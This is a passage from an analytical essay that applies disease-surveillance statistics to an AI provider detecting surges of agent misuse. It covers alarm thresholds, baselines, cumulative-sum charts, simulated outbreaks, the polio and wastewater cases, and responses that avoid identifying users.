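These figures use the normal curve, which slightly understates false alarms because a Poisson distribution has a longer upper tail. The exact Poisson rate at a threshold of 130 is about 1.1 false alarms a day. At 140 it is one every 22 days, so the predictive value is about 10%, not 24%. The error grows as the threshold rises, so a provider should set a high threshold from its own past counts rather than a formula.

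Whether 130 is better than 140 depends on how bad it is to miss a surge. Wieland and colleagues compare alarms by adding up the losses from true alarms, false alarms and missed outbreaks, each weighted by how often it happens. By the table's figures, lowering the alarm from 140 to 130 catches an extra 0.3 surges every 100 days and adds about 66 false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if missing a surge is worse than investigating about 220 false alarms. Lowering it again to 120 would add nearly 7,000 false alarms for each extra surge caught.

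### What counts as a normal day

Real counts are less regular than this. Suppose the same series averages 120 sessions on weekdays and 50 at weekends, which is still 100 a day over the week. With the alarm fixed at 130, an ordinary weekday would produce about 90 false alarms across the 500 series. A weekend surge of 40 sessions would bring the count to 90, far below the threshold.

The provider needs separate baselines for weekdays and weekends. A threshold three standard deviations above the mean is about 153 sessions on a weekday and 71 at a weekend. These thresholds would catch a 40-session surge about 71% of the time on a weekday and 98% of the time at a weekend, when there is less ordinary activity to hide it.

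Weekly patterns can differ even between sources that measure the same illnesses. English health officials screen more than 12,000 daily series (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019, *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*). Calls to the national health line almost double at weekends, when ordinary family doctors' surgeries are closed, and the surgeries are busiest around Monday. Agents that write software for companies may follow office hours while scheduled agents may not, so a provider would have to estimate the pattern for each series.

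One way to set the threshold is to use regression. Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007), in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, fitted a model to three years of emergency-department counts. The model predicts each day's count as a constant plus amounts for the day of the week, the month, any public holiday and the long-term trend. The alarm depends on the probability of a count at least as high as the actual one if the prediction were correct.

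A provider without years of data can average recent days instead. A seven-day average contains every day of the week once, so the weekly pattern cancels out, but a public holiday still distorts the average. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A smoothing and bootstrap-based framework for early outbreak detection*, adjust daily COVID-19 counts from Singapore for holidays. They multiply the total for working days by 5/T, where T is the number of working days that week, and the total for the other days by 2/(7 − T), then divide the sum by 7. In a week with a Monday holiday, the provider's series would have four days of 120 and three of 50. The plain average is 90, which wrongly suggests a quiet week. The adjusted average is (480 × 5/4 + 150 × 2/3) ÷ 7 = 100.

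The size of the random variation matters as much as the average. Respiratory visits in Jackson and colleagues' data averaged 60 a day with a standard deviation of 16, about twice that of a Poisson distribution with the same mean, although some of the excess comes from weekday and seasonal patterns that a model can remove. In 12 years of visits to a children's hospital, Wieland and colleagues found that the variance ranged from about equal to the mean to more than three times the mean, depending on the time of year. If the variance of the provider's counts were three times the mean, the standard deviation would be about 17, and an alarm at 130 would produce about 21 false alarms a day instead of 0.7.

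This variation also makes the false-alarm rate change with the calendar. Wieland and colleagues ran five standard models on the hospital data and found that every model's false-alarm rate varied by month, and most also varied by year or day of the week. Four of the five gave more false alarms in winter, when counts were most variable, than in June and July. Their own model predicts the variance as well as the average, and they found no significant drift in its false-alarm rate. At an average specificity of about 97%, it caught 58% of outbreaks that added five patients a day for a week, compared with 36% to 42% for four of the standard models. The fifth caught 68%, but its specificity was 95%, so it also gave more false alarms.

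### How much history to use

The simplest moving baseline is the method known as C1, from CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System. It sounds an alarm when

X > μ + 3σ

where X is today's count, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven days.

Seven days is very little data for estimating a standard deviation. Some weeks are unusually steady by chance, which makes the threshold too low. Using this rule on its 500 series would give the provider about eight false alarms a day, even if the counts behaved exactly as assumed at the start.

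A surge can also raise the threshold used to detect it, because its first days become part of the baseline. Suppose a 40-session surge starts on Monday and continues on Tuesday. Monday's count of about 140 enters the seven-day baseline, raising the average to about 106 and the standard deviation to about 18. Tuesday's threshold is therefore about 160, and the chance of an alarm on Tuesday drops from 80% to around 5%. The C2 variant leaves out the two most recent days, so the second and third days of a surge are still compared with days from before it began. Farrington Flexible, an algorithm used in England, gives less weight to past days that were unusually high.

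A longer baseline gives a better estimate of the standard deviation, but its average goes out of date if use is growing. Suppose agent use doubles in six weeks, roughly the pace Anthropic reported for Claude Code users in early 2026, and the share of flagged sessions stays the same. With the alarm fixed at 130, the provider would have about 23 false alarms a day after one week. After 16 days the average series would have reached 130, and about 250 of the 500 series would trigger an alarm every day with no rise in misuse.

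A moving baseline only reduces the problem, because it still compares today's count with lower counts from earlier days. At the same rate of growth, a baseline of the previous seven days would give about 6 false alarms a day, even if the provider knew the random variation exactly. The C2 baseline, which ends two days earlier, would give about 14, and a four-week baseline with the same two-day gap would give nearly 190.

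The provider can instead model the growth. The regression that Jackson and colleagues used adds the same number of visits to its prediction each day, so its predictions would fall behind use that grows by a constant percentage. The English system, RAMMIE, works with logarithms, so a trend term represents percentage growth. It had no trend term until Noufaily and colleagues added one for their tests, and the modified version detected outbreaks better.

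RAMMIE also corrects for the number of people its data cover, which changes from day to day as different clinics report. For a provider, the equivalent is using total sessions as the denominator. But even with a perfect correction for growth, a harmful operation that stays the same size gets harder to detect as ordinary use grows. Once the series averages 200 sessions a day, three standard deviations above the mean is about 242, and the chance of catching 40 extra sessions falls from 80% to about 44%. If the series averages 400, the chance is about 17%.

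Counts from before and after a sudden change may not be comparable, for example when the provider replaces the classifier that flags sessions or releases a model that attracts a new kind of customer. Hospitals had a similar problem when they switched to a new set of diagnosis codes. If the provider has kept its old sessions, it can run the new classifier on them and rebuild the baseline.

### Adding up several days

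An alarm based on one day's count is slow to catch a small, lasting rise. If 10 extra sessions a day have about a 3% chance of triggering the alarm each day, the provider would take about 35 days on average to notice them. Control charts, which factories developed to spot machines drifting out of adjustment, can catch such a rise sooner by combining evidence from several days.

One type is the exponentially weighted moving average. It mixes each new count with the previous average:

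Y(t) = ω × X(t) + (1 − ω) × Y(t − 1)

where X(t) is the count on day t and ω, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to it. The alarm uses the statistic

T(t) = [Y(t) − μ] ÷ [σ × √(ω ÷ (2 − ω))]

in which the square root allows for the fact that an average varies less than a single count. With ω at 0.4, that term is 0.5, so the smoothed series has a standard deviation of 5 and the provider can put the alarm at 115 instead of 130. A lasting rise of 10 sessions now takes about two weeks to catch. The price is that a single day of 40 extra sessions lifts the average by only 16, and the chance of catching it falls from 80% to about 57%.

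The other type is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It keeps a running total of how far the counts have been above normal:

S(t) = max[0, S(t − 1) + (X(t) − μ) ÷ σ − k]

The alarm goes off when the running total, S, passes a limit, h. Each day the provider subtracts an allowance, k, so that small excesses due to chance don't accumulate, and the total never drops below zero. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example of a process whose average should be 50 but rises at the eighth observation. By the fifteenth, the reading is only about 6 above normal, but the sum of the deviations, with no allowance subtracted, has reached 70.

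Lecture slides titled *Statistical Process Control* (2026) give the rule that k should be half the shift the chart is meant to detect. For 10 extra sessions, which is one standard deviation, k is 0.5. If h is 5, a common choice, the provider's 500 series would produce roughly 0.5 false alarms a day, similar to the simple threshold. An extra 10 sessions a day adds about 0.5 to the total each day, and the alarm goes off after about ten days on average. A one-day surge of 40 extra sessions adds 3.5, so the provider would catch it that day only about a quarter of the time.

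A provider could run a cumulative sum (CUSUM) alongside the single-day threshold, but this would roughly double the false alarms unless the provider raised both limits. Wang and colleagues left CUSUM out of their comparison because outbreaks of different sizes call for different settings. A provider watching for new kinds of misuse wouldn't know their size in advance either.

### What injected outbreaks show about disease alarms

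To measure what an alarm misses, researchers need to know when outbreaks happened, and health departments rarely have a complete record. *Measuring Outbreak-Detection Performance By Using Controlled Feature Set Simulations* (Mandl, Reis and Cassa) describes adding simulated cases to real daily counts. The real counts supply the noise, and the researchers know exactly when each simulated outbreak starts and how big it is.

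Researchers vary the size, length and shape of the simulated outbreaks. A five-day outbreak might add 10 visits every day, or 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, or 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. To get many tests out of one set of data, they start outbreaks on days 1, 11 and 21, remove them, and repeat the test with days 2, 12 and 22. The gaps between outbreaks have to be longer than the alarm's memory, so that one outbreak doesn't affect the detection of the next. Before comparing methods, they adjust each threshold to give the same number of false alarms, so that a method doesn't look more sensitive just because it raises more alarms.

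Jackson and colleagues used this approach to compare six algorithms on counts from nine emergency departments around Seattle. They simulated 310 outbreaks based on five historical patterns, including those of an accidental anthrax release in the Soviet Union in 1979 and a measles outbreak in the Netherlands. Each outbreak lasted 1 to 32 days and added 5 to 50 cases. They placed each one at 183 dates in four series and set every algorithm to give one alert per 100 days.

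| Algorithm | Share of the 310 outbreaks detected |
|---|---|
| C1 (previous seven days) | 34% |
| C3 (C2 summed over three days) | 36% |
| C2 (seven days, skipping the last two) | 39% |
| Weighted average, ω = 0.4 | 41% |
| Weighted average, ω = 0.9 | 45% |
| Regression | 54% |

The regression probably performed best partly because it was the only method that corrected for weekdays, and all four series had strong weekly patterns. Even so, it missed nearly half the outbreaks. When 35 extra influenza-like cases appeared on one day in a series that averaged 35, it caught them 84% of the time, but with 20 extra cases it caught them less than half the time. Jackson and colleagues point out that a doctor, or an epidemiologist looking at a graph, would probably notice the largest jumps anyway, and that the alarms were unreliable for the slow or moderate rises where a statistical method would be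 most useful.

Some of the apparent successes were luck. An alarm that sounds at random once in 100 days has a 27% chance of sounding at least once during a 32-day outbreak, and the study counts that as a detection. One alarm per 100 days is also a high rate by the standards of the worked example, since it would give a provider with 500 series five alarms a day.

The results were no better in a poorer country with less data. Solomon Islands, with a population of about 650,000, collects weekly counts of a few syndromes from ten hospitals and clinics. In *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting*, Craig, Joshua and colleagues (2018) added artificial outbreaks to the data, raising the expected number of cases by 50%, 100%, 150% or 200%. The median detection rates were 11.8%, 21.3%, 27.5% and 40.5% respectively, so the system missed most outbreaks even when cases tripled. The median false-alert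 rate was 10.8%. Detection varied widely between sites and syndromes, and was highest, at 62.2%, for very large outbreaks of diarrhoea. Staff still valued the system, especially for following large outbreaks they already knew about.

### Many narrow series or a few broad ones

The two studies reached different conclusions about which series work best because they added outbreaks differently. Jackson and colleagues added a fixed number of cases and caught outbreaks most easily where ordinary counts were low, since 20 extra cases stand out more against 2 than against 60. The regression found 85% of outbreaks in a series averaging 2 cases a day and 28% in one averaging 60. Craig and colleagues added a fixed percentage and did better where ordinary counts were high and stable. A 40% rise is four standard deviations for a Poisson series averaging 100 and only 1.3 for one averaging 10.

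A harmful operation is more like a fixed number of sessions, so narrow series should help a provider. Suppose the provider splits each of its 500 series into ten, such as scanning aimed at hospitals or at banks, and each new series averages 10 sessions a day. A surge of 40 sessions in one of them would bring its count to about 50. With the alarm set at 30, the provider would catch almost every such surge and have a false alarm across all 5,000 series about once every 800 days. If there were one surge every 100 days, close to nine in ten alarms would be real. No threshold for the original 500 series would perform nearly as well.

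Dividing the counts works only if the surge falls into one narrow series. If the 40 sessions are spread evenly across ten series, each rises by 4 and the provider will miss the surge. Mandl and colleagues found the same pattern with two hospitals, where combined counts were better for outbreaks that affected both and separate counts were better when only one was affected. They suggested running both kinds of model together. A provider also can't divide the counts too finely, because a series with very few sessions may describe a single customer and so no longer belong in the first tier.

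### Faster than a doctor

An alarm that catches every outbreak is of little use if someone else notices first. *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak* (Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues, 2006) simulated anthrax attacks on the area around Norfolk, Virginia, to compare detection from pooled data with detection through ordinary diagnosis.

The researchers' model simulated an anthrax attack, calculating where the spores would drift, who would breathe in enough to be infected, when they would fall ill, whether they would see a doctor and whether the doctor would order a blood test. They added the resulting visits to real records of respiratory complaints, forecast each day's count from past counts, and applied a cumulative sum to the differences between each count and its forecast. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of three amounts of anthrax. The largest, 1 kg, infected 49,000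 people on average.

Doctors found the first case of a 1 kg attack after an average of 3.7 days. The researchers set the alarm at two different levels:

- At a specificity of 0.9, which means a false alarm about every 10 days, the pooled data caught every 1 kg attack and were ahead of the doctors in 59% of runs. The average gain was about a day.
- At a specificity of 0.975, or a false alarm about every 40 days, they still caught 98% of attacks but were first in only 28% of runs. The average gain shrank to about eight hours.

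Sensitivity barely changed between the two settings, but most of the early warning disappeared. At the smallest attack size, the share of simulated attacks that surveillance caught first fell from 51% to 19%. With anthrax, a one-day delay in antibiotics can lead to thousands more deaths. The simulation results depend on estimates such as how often doctors order blood tests for people with early symptoms.

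Both of these settings would produce too many false alarms to be usable for the provider in the worked example. Across 500 series, a specificity of 0.9 means 50 false alarms a day, and 0.975 means 12 or 13. The alarm at 130 has a specificity of about 0.999, so if agent surges behave at all like the anthrax simulation, both results probably overstate how often the alarm would go off before a victim reports an attack or a reviewer notices one strange session.

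### How a provider could test its own alarm

A provider can run the same kind of test on data it already has. It would start by running the alarm on a year of daily counts, with nothing added, and adjusting the threshold until there are no more alarms than staff can investigate. With 500 series, a year contains 182,500 daily counts, enough to measure a false-alarm rate of one in 740 without relying on the normal curve.

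The provider would then add simulated surges to a different stretch of data, because an alarm tuned and tested on the same counts will look better than it is. The surges could range from 5 to 60 extra sessions and last from a day to a month, with some arriving all at once and others building up slowly. Starting each surge on many different dates would show whether the alarm is weaker on busy weekdays or during periods of fast growth. The provider would tabulate the share caught and the average delay for each size and shape. It could then state, for example, that the alarm catches a one-day surge of 40 extra sessions four times out of five but almost never catches one of 10.

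Mandl and colleagues warn that testing a threshold by adding numbers to a count skips the step in which software sorts patients into syndromes. For a provider, the skipped step would be its classifier. If the classifier flags only 70% of harmful sessions, a surge of 40 adds 28 to the count, and the chance of an alarm at 130 falls from 80% to about 43%. To test the classifier too, the provider could have staff run harmless imitations of misuse from marked accounts, let the classifier process them like other traffic, and remove them from the counts afterwards. The imitations would have to be realistic, and operators who deliberately stay below the threshold would still avoid detection more often than the test predicts.

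The provider should also record when and how each real incident first came to light. Buehler and colleagues recommend that health departments do this routinely, including for outbreaks they detected late or missed. After a year or two, the provider could compare the date of each alarm with the date of the first complaint from a victim. Buckeridge and colleagues had to simulate this comparison.

Injected surges can't reveal misuse that was already present when counting began. The method treats past counts as pure noise, which Mandl and colleagues accept is wrong for natural diseases because the records are bound to contain some hidden outbreaks. If 20 of the 100 sessions flagged on an ordinary day come from a fraud operation that has run steadily since before the provider began counting, those 20 are part of the baseline, and the alarm will go off only if the operation grows.

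## Checking an alarm and responding without naming anyone

After an alarm, health department staff have to find out why the count rose, and they can do much of this without learning who any patient is. They look for faults in the data and harmless explanations, check whether another source shows the same rise, work out which place or age group it comes from, and choose a response.

For almost three years, New York City's health department checked alarms, which it calls signals, for vomiting and diarrhoea. Balter, Weiss and colleagues describe the process in *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*. An analyst and a physician decided together whether to investigate and how far to go. For a citywide rise, they checked whether one or two hospitals accounted for most of the cases, then phoned those hospitals' emergency departments to ask whether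 staff had noticed anything unusual. For a rise in one hospital or ZIP code, they first read a list of the patients' ages and complaints. They also looked at sales of over-the-counter medicines.

If staff were still worried, they asked the hospitals for that day's log from midnight to midday. Hospitals that kept paper logs blacked out the identifying details before faxing the logs. Staff read medical charts only for the signals that worried them most, and only occasionally phoned a patient.

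Researchers in Ontario, Canada, wrote down a similar process as a three-phase protocol. Staff first rule out misclassified, missing or duplicated data. They then look for clustering by person, place and time, and finally use other information to judge how much the alarm matters. *Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response* (Rivera, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial of this protocol with 15 local health agencies.

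An AI provider could begin the same way. If the count of sessions in which agents scan other people's computers jumps from 100 to 140, a software update may have started recording some sessions twice, or the provider may have replaced its classifier. A security firm may have signed up to test its clients' networks with their permission, or a university class may be doing an exercise. Staff can check several of these explanations without reading any conversations, by looking at the release log, the total number of sessions that day and the number of accounts behind the extra ones.

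### How many alarms turn out to be outbreaks

Few alarms lead to an outbreak that nobody knew about. Besides the New York and Ontario studies, *A Syndrome-Based Surveillance System for Infectious Diseases Among Asylum Seekers* (El-Khatib, Taus and colleagues, 2019) gives counts from seven Austrian reception centres, and *A cost-effectiveness analysis of three components of a syndromic surveillance system* (Ding, Sauerborn and colleagues, 2015) gives counts from clinics, schools and pharmacies in rural China.

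| Where and when | Alarms | What staff found |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2001–2004 | 236 signals (98 citywide, 138 local) | Seasonal norovirus and rotavirus, and one citywide rise after a blackout; no outbreak behind any local signal |
| Austria, 2015–2018 | 405 signals, of which 26 became alerts | No outbreak |
| Rural China, 2012–2013 | 40 signals | 5 outbreaks |
| Ontario, 2013–2015 | 1,969 alerts | No outbreak |

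In New York, 73 of the 98 citywide signals came during the norovirus and rotavirus seasons. Those signals were real, but doctors expect these illnesses every year. The record for local signals is worse, although Balter and colleagues could not investigate them thoroughly. Emergency departments order few laboratory tests for stomach illness, patients had usually gone home by the time a signal appeared, and staff wrote up only 20 of the 236 investigations. Some local signals may have been small outbreaks that nobody could confirm.

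The department also learned of 49 gastrointestinal outbreaks in other ways during the same period, and its alarms detected none of them. In 36 of these outbreaks, few or no patients had gone to an emergency department. Another outbreak affected 150 children at a grade school, and 65 of them went to the same hospital, where a doctor reported the outbreak that day. The hospital was not yet part of the surveillance system, so the researchers obtained its data and ran the usual analysis afterwards. They found one clear signal, six diarrhoea cases in a ZIP code where 0.2 would be normal. The researchers concluded that staff would probably have ignored it, because 24 of the 138 local signals had been larger.

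The alarm was weak partly because the system counted vomiting and diarrhoea separately and put all ages together. An analysis of children aged 5 to 17 gave stronger signals on two consecutive days. But in a simulation, adding analyses for four age groups and three combinations of symptoms produced 296 more signals a year, compared with roughly 86 before. Narrow series help a provider in the same way, but each one added is another source of alarms to check.

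The Austrian system produced a signal when a day's cases of a syndrome at one centre exceeded the average of the previous 14 days by two standard deviations. As a check, it raised an alert only after signals on two consecutive days. After every signal, the system's manager phoned the centre to ask what illness was behind it. The agency sent the Ministry of Health weekly reports, but contacted it immediately only when there was an alert. About 6% of the signals became alerts. None of the alerts grew into an outbreak, so we can't tell from the Austrian data whether the two-day rule would have raised an alert about a real one in time.

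In the worked example of a provider with 500 series and an alarm at 130, chance alone would produce alarms on two consecutive days in the same series less than once a year, compared with about five single-day alarms a week. But a provider that waited for a second alarm would miss every surge that lasted only a day. It would catch about 64% of two-day surges of 40 sessions, assuming the first day didn't raise the baseline. Waiting also wouldn't filter out false alarms with a lasting cause, such as the new security firm.

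China's result looks best, at one outbreak for every eight signals. Staff excluded 12 of the 40 signals as irrelevant and followed up another 23 by gathering more data and taking preventive measures, without confirming an outbreak. Ding and colleagues could not tell whether those measures prevented anything. The yield also differed between the two provinces. Hubei recorded four signals, all from one primary school and all real, while Jiangxi recorded 36, of which one was real. The provinces shared a written procedure, but different university teams ran it with different working methods, so staff may well have disagreed about what to record as a signal. People running other systems should therefore not expect to match the yield of 5 in 40. Checking the signals accounted for less than 1% of the system's annual running costs, or about $1,300 across four counties.

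Ontario's trial shows how hard it is to get people to follow a procedure. Agencies with the protocol checked only 24% of alerts for data faults, compared with 8% at agencies without it. In the first year, agencies with the protocol acted on 18% of their alerts and the others on 82%. In the second year, agencies with the protocol acted on 58% and the others on 38%. Rivera and colleagues could not fully explain the reversal. An ice storm disrupted the data in the first winter, and the second winter had a severe influenza season. Neither group detected an outbreak, so the trial can't show which agencies used their time better.

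The most common response to an alert in Ontario was "watchful waiting", which means looking again the next day. Staff chose it for a third of all alerts, and many told the researchers that they would not take an alert seriously until it repeated. Balter and colleagues point out that waiting gives up the speed that is supposed to justify syndromic surveillance. In the anthrax simulation described earlier, pooled data at the more sensitive setting led to detection about a day earlier than doctors on average, so waiting one day would have eliminated that lead.

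Small agencies struggled most in Ontario because they had few staff and unstable counts from a single hospital. England avoids this by having one central team assess every alert and pass on only those that meet set criteria. A large AI provider already has all its data in one place and could do the same.

### Finding a second signal

A second source of evidence can confirm an alarm only if it could have contradicted the alarm. In September 2025, scientists sequencing all the genetic material in sewage from a treatment plant serving over a million people in Cook County, Illinois, found 43 fragments of measles virus among more than 900 million fragments. *Detection of a Single Measles Infection Using Untargeted Ultra-Deep Metagenomic Sequencing* (Poretsky, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) describes two checks on this faint result. The researchers ran PCR, a different test, on samples from four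 dates, and only the sample from the original date was positive. They then compared the fragments with the virus from a child whose home and hospital both drained to that plant, and the sequences matched apart from one probable error.

The county health department already knew about the child and was following up the case, so nobody needed to do more. Requests for doctors to look out for measles and daily checks of emergency-department data turned up no other cases.

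Repeating the original test would have been a much weaker check. The standard sewage test missed the Wisconsin measles patient because the virus had a mutation where the test's probe attaches, so a second run would have missed it too. *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* reports that two other methods found the virus, and that the test's developers then added a second probe.

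If a provider checks one series against another that depends on the same classifier, both can be wrong for the same reason. For example, if the classifier mistakes a popular new programming tool for an attack, both will rise. Decoy servers and reports from organisations that agents attack are better checks because they don't depend on the provider's software.

A good second signal can greatly increase the share of alarms that are real. Suppose that decoys also record a rise in 60% of real surges but on only 5% of ordinary days. In the worked example, the provider gets about 68 false alarms and 0.8 real ones every 100 days. If staff pursue only the alarms that the decoys confirm, they get about 3.4 false alarms and 0.5 real ones. The positive predictive value rises from about 1% to 12%, but the provider misses four in ten of the surges it would otherwise have caught. It should therefore use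 the second signal to decide how much effort to put into each alarm, and keep watching the alarms that the decoys don't confirm.

### Six toilets in Wisconsin

Narrowing down the source of a signal can bring investigators very close to a single person. In January 2022, a sewage sample from a Wisconsin treatment plant serving more than 100,000 people contained an odd version of the coronavirus. Virologists call such versions cryptic lineages because they appear in sewage but not in patient samples, and often in only one place.

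Virologists Marc Johnson of the University of Missouri and David O'Connor of the University of Wisconsin worked with state health officials to find the source. MIT Technology Review's *How scientists traced a mysterious covid case back to six toilets* describes how they followed the signal upstream from the plant to a pumping station and then to the edge of the city. Wherever the sewer branched, they tested to see which branch carried the lineage. Mahon (2022), in *Sewer sleuthing, air vacuuming scientists keep tabs on COVID-19*, adds that they used a map of manholes to choose the samples that would rule out the most territory.

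Utility engineers used machines to collect sewage over 24 hours at each point. The lineage made up a larger share of the coronavirus in the samples as the team moved closer to the source. Five months after the first detection, and after sampling about 50 manholes, they had traced the lineage to one commercial building with about 30 employees, and then to a single sewer line serving six toilets.

On some days, the concentration there was around two billion copies of viral genetic material per litre. The researchers estimated that about 200 gallons of sewage from the building mixed with 8 million gallons in the district's main line. That dilutes the virus 40,000 times, to about 50,000 copies per litre, close to what they had been measuring downstream. One person could therefore account for the signal detected in a whole district's sewage.

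They also had to rule out animals. O'Connor had taken colleagues to a dog park to ask owners for samples, and Johnson had suspected organic fertiliser. Genetic tests on the building's sewage found almost entirely human material, and the next most common species, chicken, made up less than 0.05%.

By now the team was studying a small group of coworkers rather than a whole city. Johnson wondered whether it was ethical not to tell them. The researchers and officials decided to explain the situation to the company and ask whether they could offer voluntary tests. They presented the work to its managers as an attempt to understand an unexpected finding, since they had no evidence of a public danger. They did not name the city or the company in their published results.

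In June 2022, 19 of the employees took nasal swabs. All the results were negative, and the researchers never found the infected person. That person may have been an employee who didn't take a test, or the virus may have been living only in someone's gut, where a nasal swab would miss it. The team could test stool but didn't have approval to do so at the time. In November 2022, Mahon said stool samples were the planned next step, but the signal was already fading. By January 2023, after 13 months, the lineage was undetectable. The search had gone as far as volunteers and approved tests allowed, though the state may have had the legal power to require more. According to MIT Technology Review, the researchers have since obtained approval for stool tests and hope to use them in other cases.

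Officials elsewhere didn't start such a search. CNN (2023) reported on a cryptic lineage that had appeared for about two years in sewage from Columbus, Ohio, and from a town an hour's drive away. Johnson thought it might come from one person who lived in one place and commuted to the other. Local health officials said the lineage posed no threat to the public and that they were not actively pursuing it. Amy Kirby, who led CDC's wastewater programme, said her team looks for variants that are becoming more common in a community, and cryptic lineages were not. She also said the system was not meant to identify individuals, and Johnson agreed that such searches should not be routine.

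A provider could trace a signal toward its source in much the same way. It could split the flagged sessions by the tool the agents used, the kind of target, the country or the age of the account, then keep splitting the group where flagged sessions were most concentrated. If each split halved the group, 12 splits would narrow 100,000 accounts to fewer than 30. The Wisconsin team needed months because an engineer had to visit each manhole. A database query takes seconds, and the same database holds the account names, so a provider has to decide in advance how small a group its staff may examine before the search amounts to identifying account holders.

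### Polio in London and New York

In London, sewage testing detected poliovirus before any patient was identified. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) and its partners usually find one to three polioviruses a year in British sewage, each unrelated to the others. In February 2022, a sample from the Beckton treatment works, which serves almost 4 million people, contained a virus descended from the live oral vaccine. Britain stopped using that vaccine in 2004, but some other countries still use it. In rare cases, viruses descended from it can paralyse unvaccinated people. The same virus appeared again in April with new mutations, which led UKHSA to declare a national incident, according to Hackney Citizen's *Poliovirus detected in sewage from north-east London*.

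UKHSA's *Immediate actions in response to detection of a ‘circulating’ vaccine derived polio* (2022) explains that officials acted because the samples were related, which suggested that people were infecting one another. A provider can look for similar links. Forty scanning sessions that all use the same unusual code are more worrying than forty that have nothing in common.

Officials also had a graded list of responses ready. UKHSA's *Identification of poliovirus type 2 PV2 in London sewage* (2022), an early briefing, put the finding at Level 2 (C) of the national polio guidelines. The finding moved to Level 3 (A) once the virus met the definition of "circulating", based on more than 60 days of detections and a genetic link to viruses in Israel and the United States.

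UKHSA then sampled further up the sewers. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Children in London to be offered polio vaccine booster* lists eight boroughs where the virus appeared, including Hackney and Camden. The search went no narrower than boroughs, and those eight got priority for vaccination. The Conversation's *Polio vaccine boosters offered to London children* (2022) reported that on 10 August the government's vaccine advisers recommended an extra dose for every child aged one to nine in London. That was nearly a million children, including those whose vaccinations were up to date. Family doctors contacted parents because of their child's age, without suspecting any particular child of carrying the virus.

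UKHSA reminded doctors to report any patient with sudden, unexplained limb weakness and to send two stool samples taken 48 hours apart. It extended sewage testing to 18 areas outside London and found no sign of the virus there. UKHSA's *Polio vaccine catch-up campaign for London* reports 135 virus samples from 30 sewage samples between February and early November, none in the following months, and no paralysed patient in England. UKHSA thinks the virus probably arrived with someone who had recently had the oral vaccine abroad, but the response worked without finding that person. It is uncertain how much of the decline was due to the catch-up vaccinations, because no comparable city went without them.

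In New York, health officials learned of a patient before they found the virus in sewage. *Public Health Response to a Case of Paralytic Poliomyelitis* describes an unvaccinated young adult in Rockland County who was hospitalised with a fever, a stiff neck and weak limbs. On 18 July 2022 the state told CDC that his stool contained poliovirus. Scientists then tested sewage from Rockland and a neighbouring county, collected between May and July to monitor COVID-19. Some samples contained virus genetically linked to the patient's, according to AJN Off the Charts' *Poliovirus still a threat*. The patient had not travelled in the month before, so someone else had infected him, and that person remained unknown.

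Officials learned from the sewage results that the problem was larger than one patient. ContagionLive's *Polio case in US region with low vaccination despite affluence* reported that officials asked doctors in the affected counties to look for milder infections, with symptoms such as a slight fever or a sore throat. EBSCO's *Vaccine derived polio and how big of a problem is it* mentions new vaccination campaigns.

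Warnings are a less burdensome response, and officials often use them while the cause is still uncertain. Idaho's health department alerted health care providers on 1 August 2025, two days after the second of two detections of measles in sewage, according to WAA's *Measles Fact Sheet* (2026). Maui Now (2025) reported that Hawaii told the public about a positive measles sample when it had no suspected cases, though the result had taken 15 days to arrive. After New York City's blackout in August 2003, the health department noticed a rise in diarrhoea and advised people to throw away perishable food bought before the power failed, which was good advice whether or not the food had caused the rise.

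### Responses that apply to every agent

A provider can respond to a verified alarm without identifying an operator by tightening safeguards for everyone, suspending a tool, or warning organisations that are likely targets of attacks by agents. The first two harm innocent users whose requests are refused or who lose a tool, whereas an extra dose of polio vaccine does little harm to a child who didn't need it.

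Suppose the provider handles 10 million agent sessions a day and responds to a surge of 40 scanning sessions by making its classifier stricter. If the new setting wrongly refuses one ordinary session in 10,000, it will refuse 1,000 innocent sessions a day to stop at most 40 harmful ones. The wrongful refusals will mainly affect people whose legitimate work resembles an attack, such as security staff testing their own systems. The provider could reduce them by asking operators to confirm that they own the computers before a scan begins, although a dishonest operator could lie. Stricter safeguards are enough when innocent users rarely make such requests, or when a small obstacle makes the misuse unprofitable.

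Suspending the scanning tool would stop the harmful sessions more reliably, at least until their operators found another tool or provider. But if one session in 500 uses the tool, 20,000 sessions a day would lose it, and some agents would stop halfway through a job. A suspension is easiest to justify for a few hours, while staff fix a fault in the tool or trace the rise to a smaller group. If they find that the extra sessions come from accounts less than a week old, and such accounts make up 5% of the tool's use, suspending it only for new accounts would cut the number of affected sessions to 1,000 a day without anyone needing to know who owned the accounts.

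A provider can send a warning without burdening ordinary users. It can tell hospitals, for example, that agents are probing a particular weakness in their login systems, and explain how to recognise and fix it, without mentioning any account. The burden falls on the hospitals' technical staff, who will stop reading if most warnings are wrong. At the rates in the worked example, a provider that sent a warning after every alarm would send about 85 false warnings for each real one. Checking alarms against decoys first would reduce that to about seven, which is easier to defend when the advice is worth following anyway. Fixing a weak login, for example, also protects a hospital from human attackers.

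Warnings can also help a provider check an alarm. New York City's health department asked emergency-department staff to report clusters of similar patients, and a provider could similarly ask hospitals to report attempted break-ins. Several reports from organisations that had not been in touch with one another would give the provider a second signal, independent of its own classifier.

The provider then has to keep counting scanning sessions. The World Health Organization requires 12 months without a detection before it stops treating the UK as infected with polio, so the first few clear months in London were not enough. If scanning falls after the provider suspends the tool, it should restore the tool and see whether scanning rises again. A lower count can also mean that operators have learned to disguise their sessions, so activity at decoys and reports from victims should also fall before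 staff treat the problem as solved.

These measures can be enough to prevent future harm that depends on something the provider can restrict or the targets can repair. They do much less for a hospital that an agent has already broken into. A warning may help its staff find the intrusion, but a stricter classifier won't recover stolen patient records, and suspending the scanning tool won't stop an operator who already has the passwords from logging in.

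## Deciding when an alarm justifies identification

Once an agent has broken into a hospital's systems, tightening settings for every user comes too late, and somebody has to find out who is running the agent. The escalation trigger determines when staff may go beyond aggregate counts and identify individual users. If the trigger is easy to meet, staff will look up many people who have done nothing wrong, but if it is strict, they may not identify the operator until after the patient records have been stolen.

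### What leads a health department to a name

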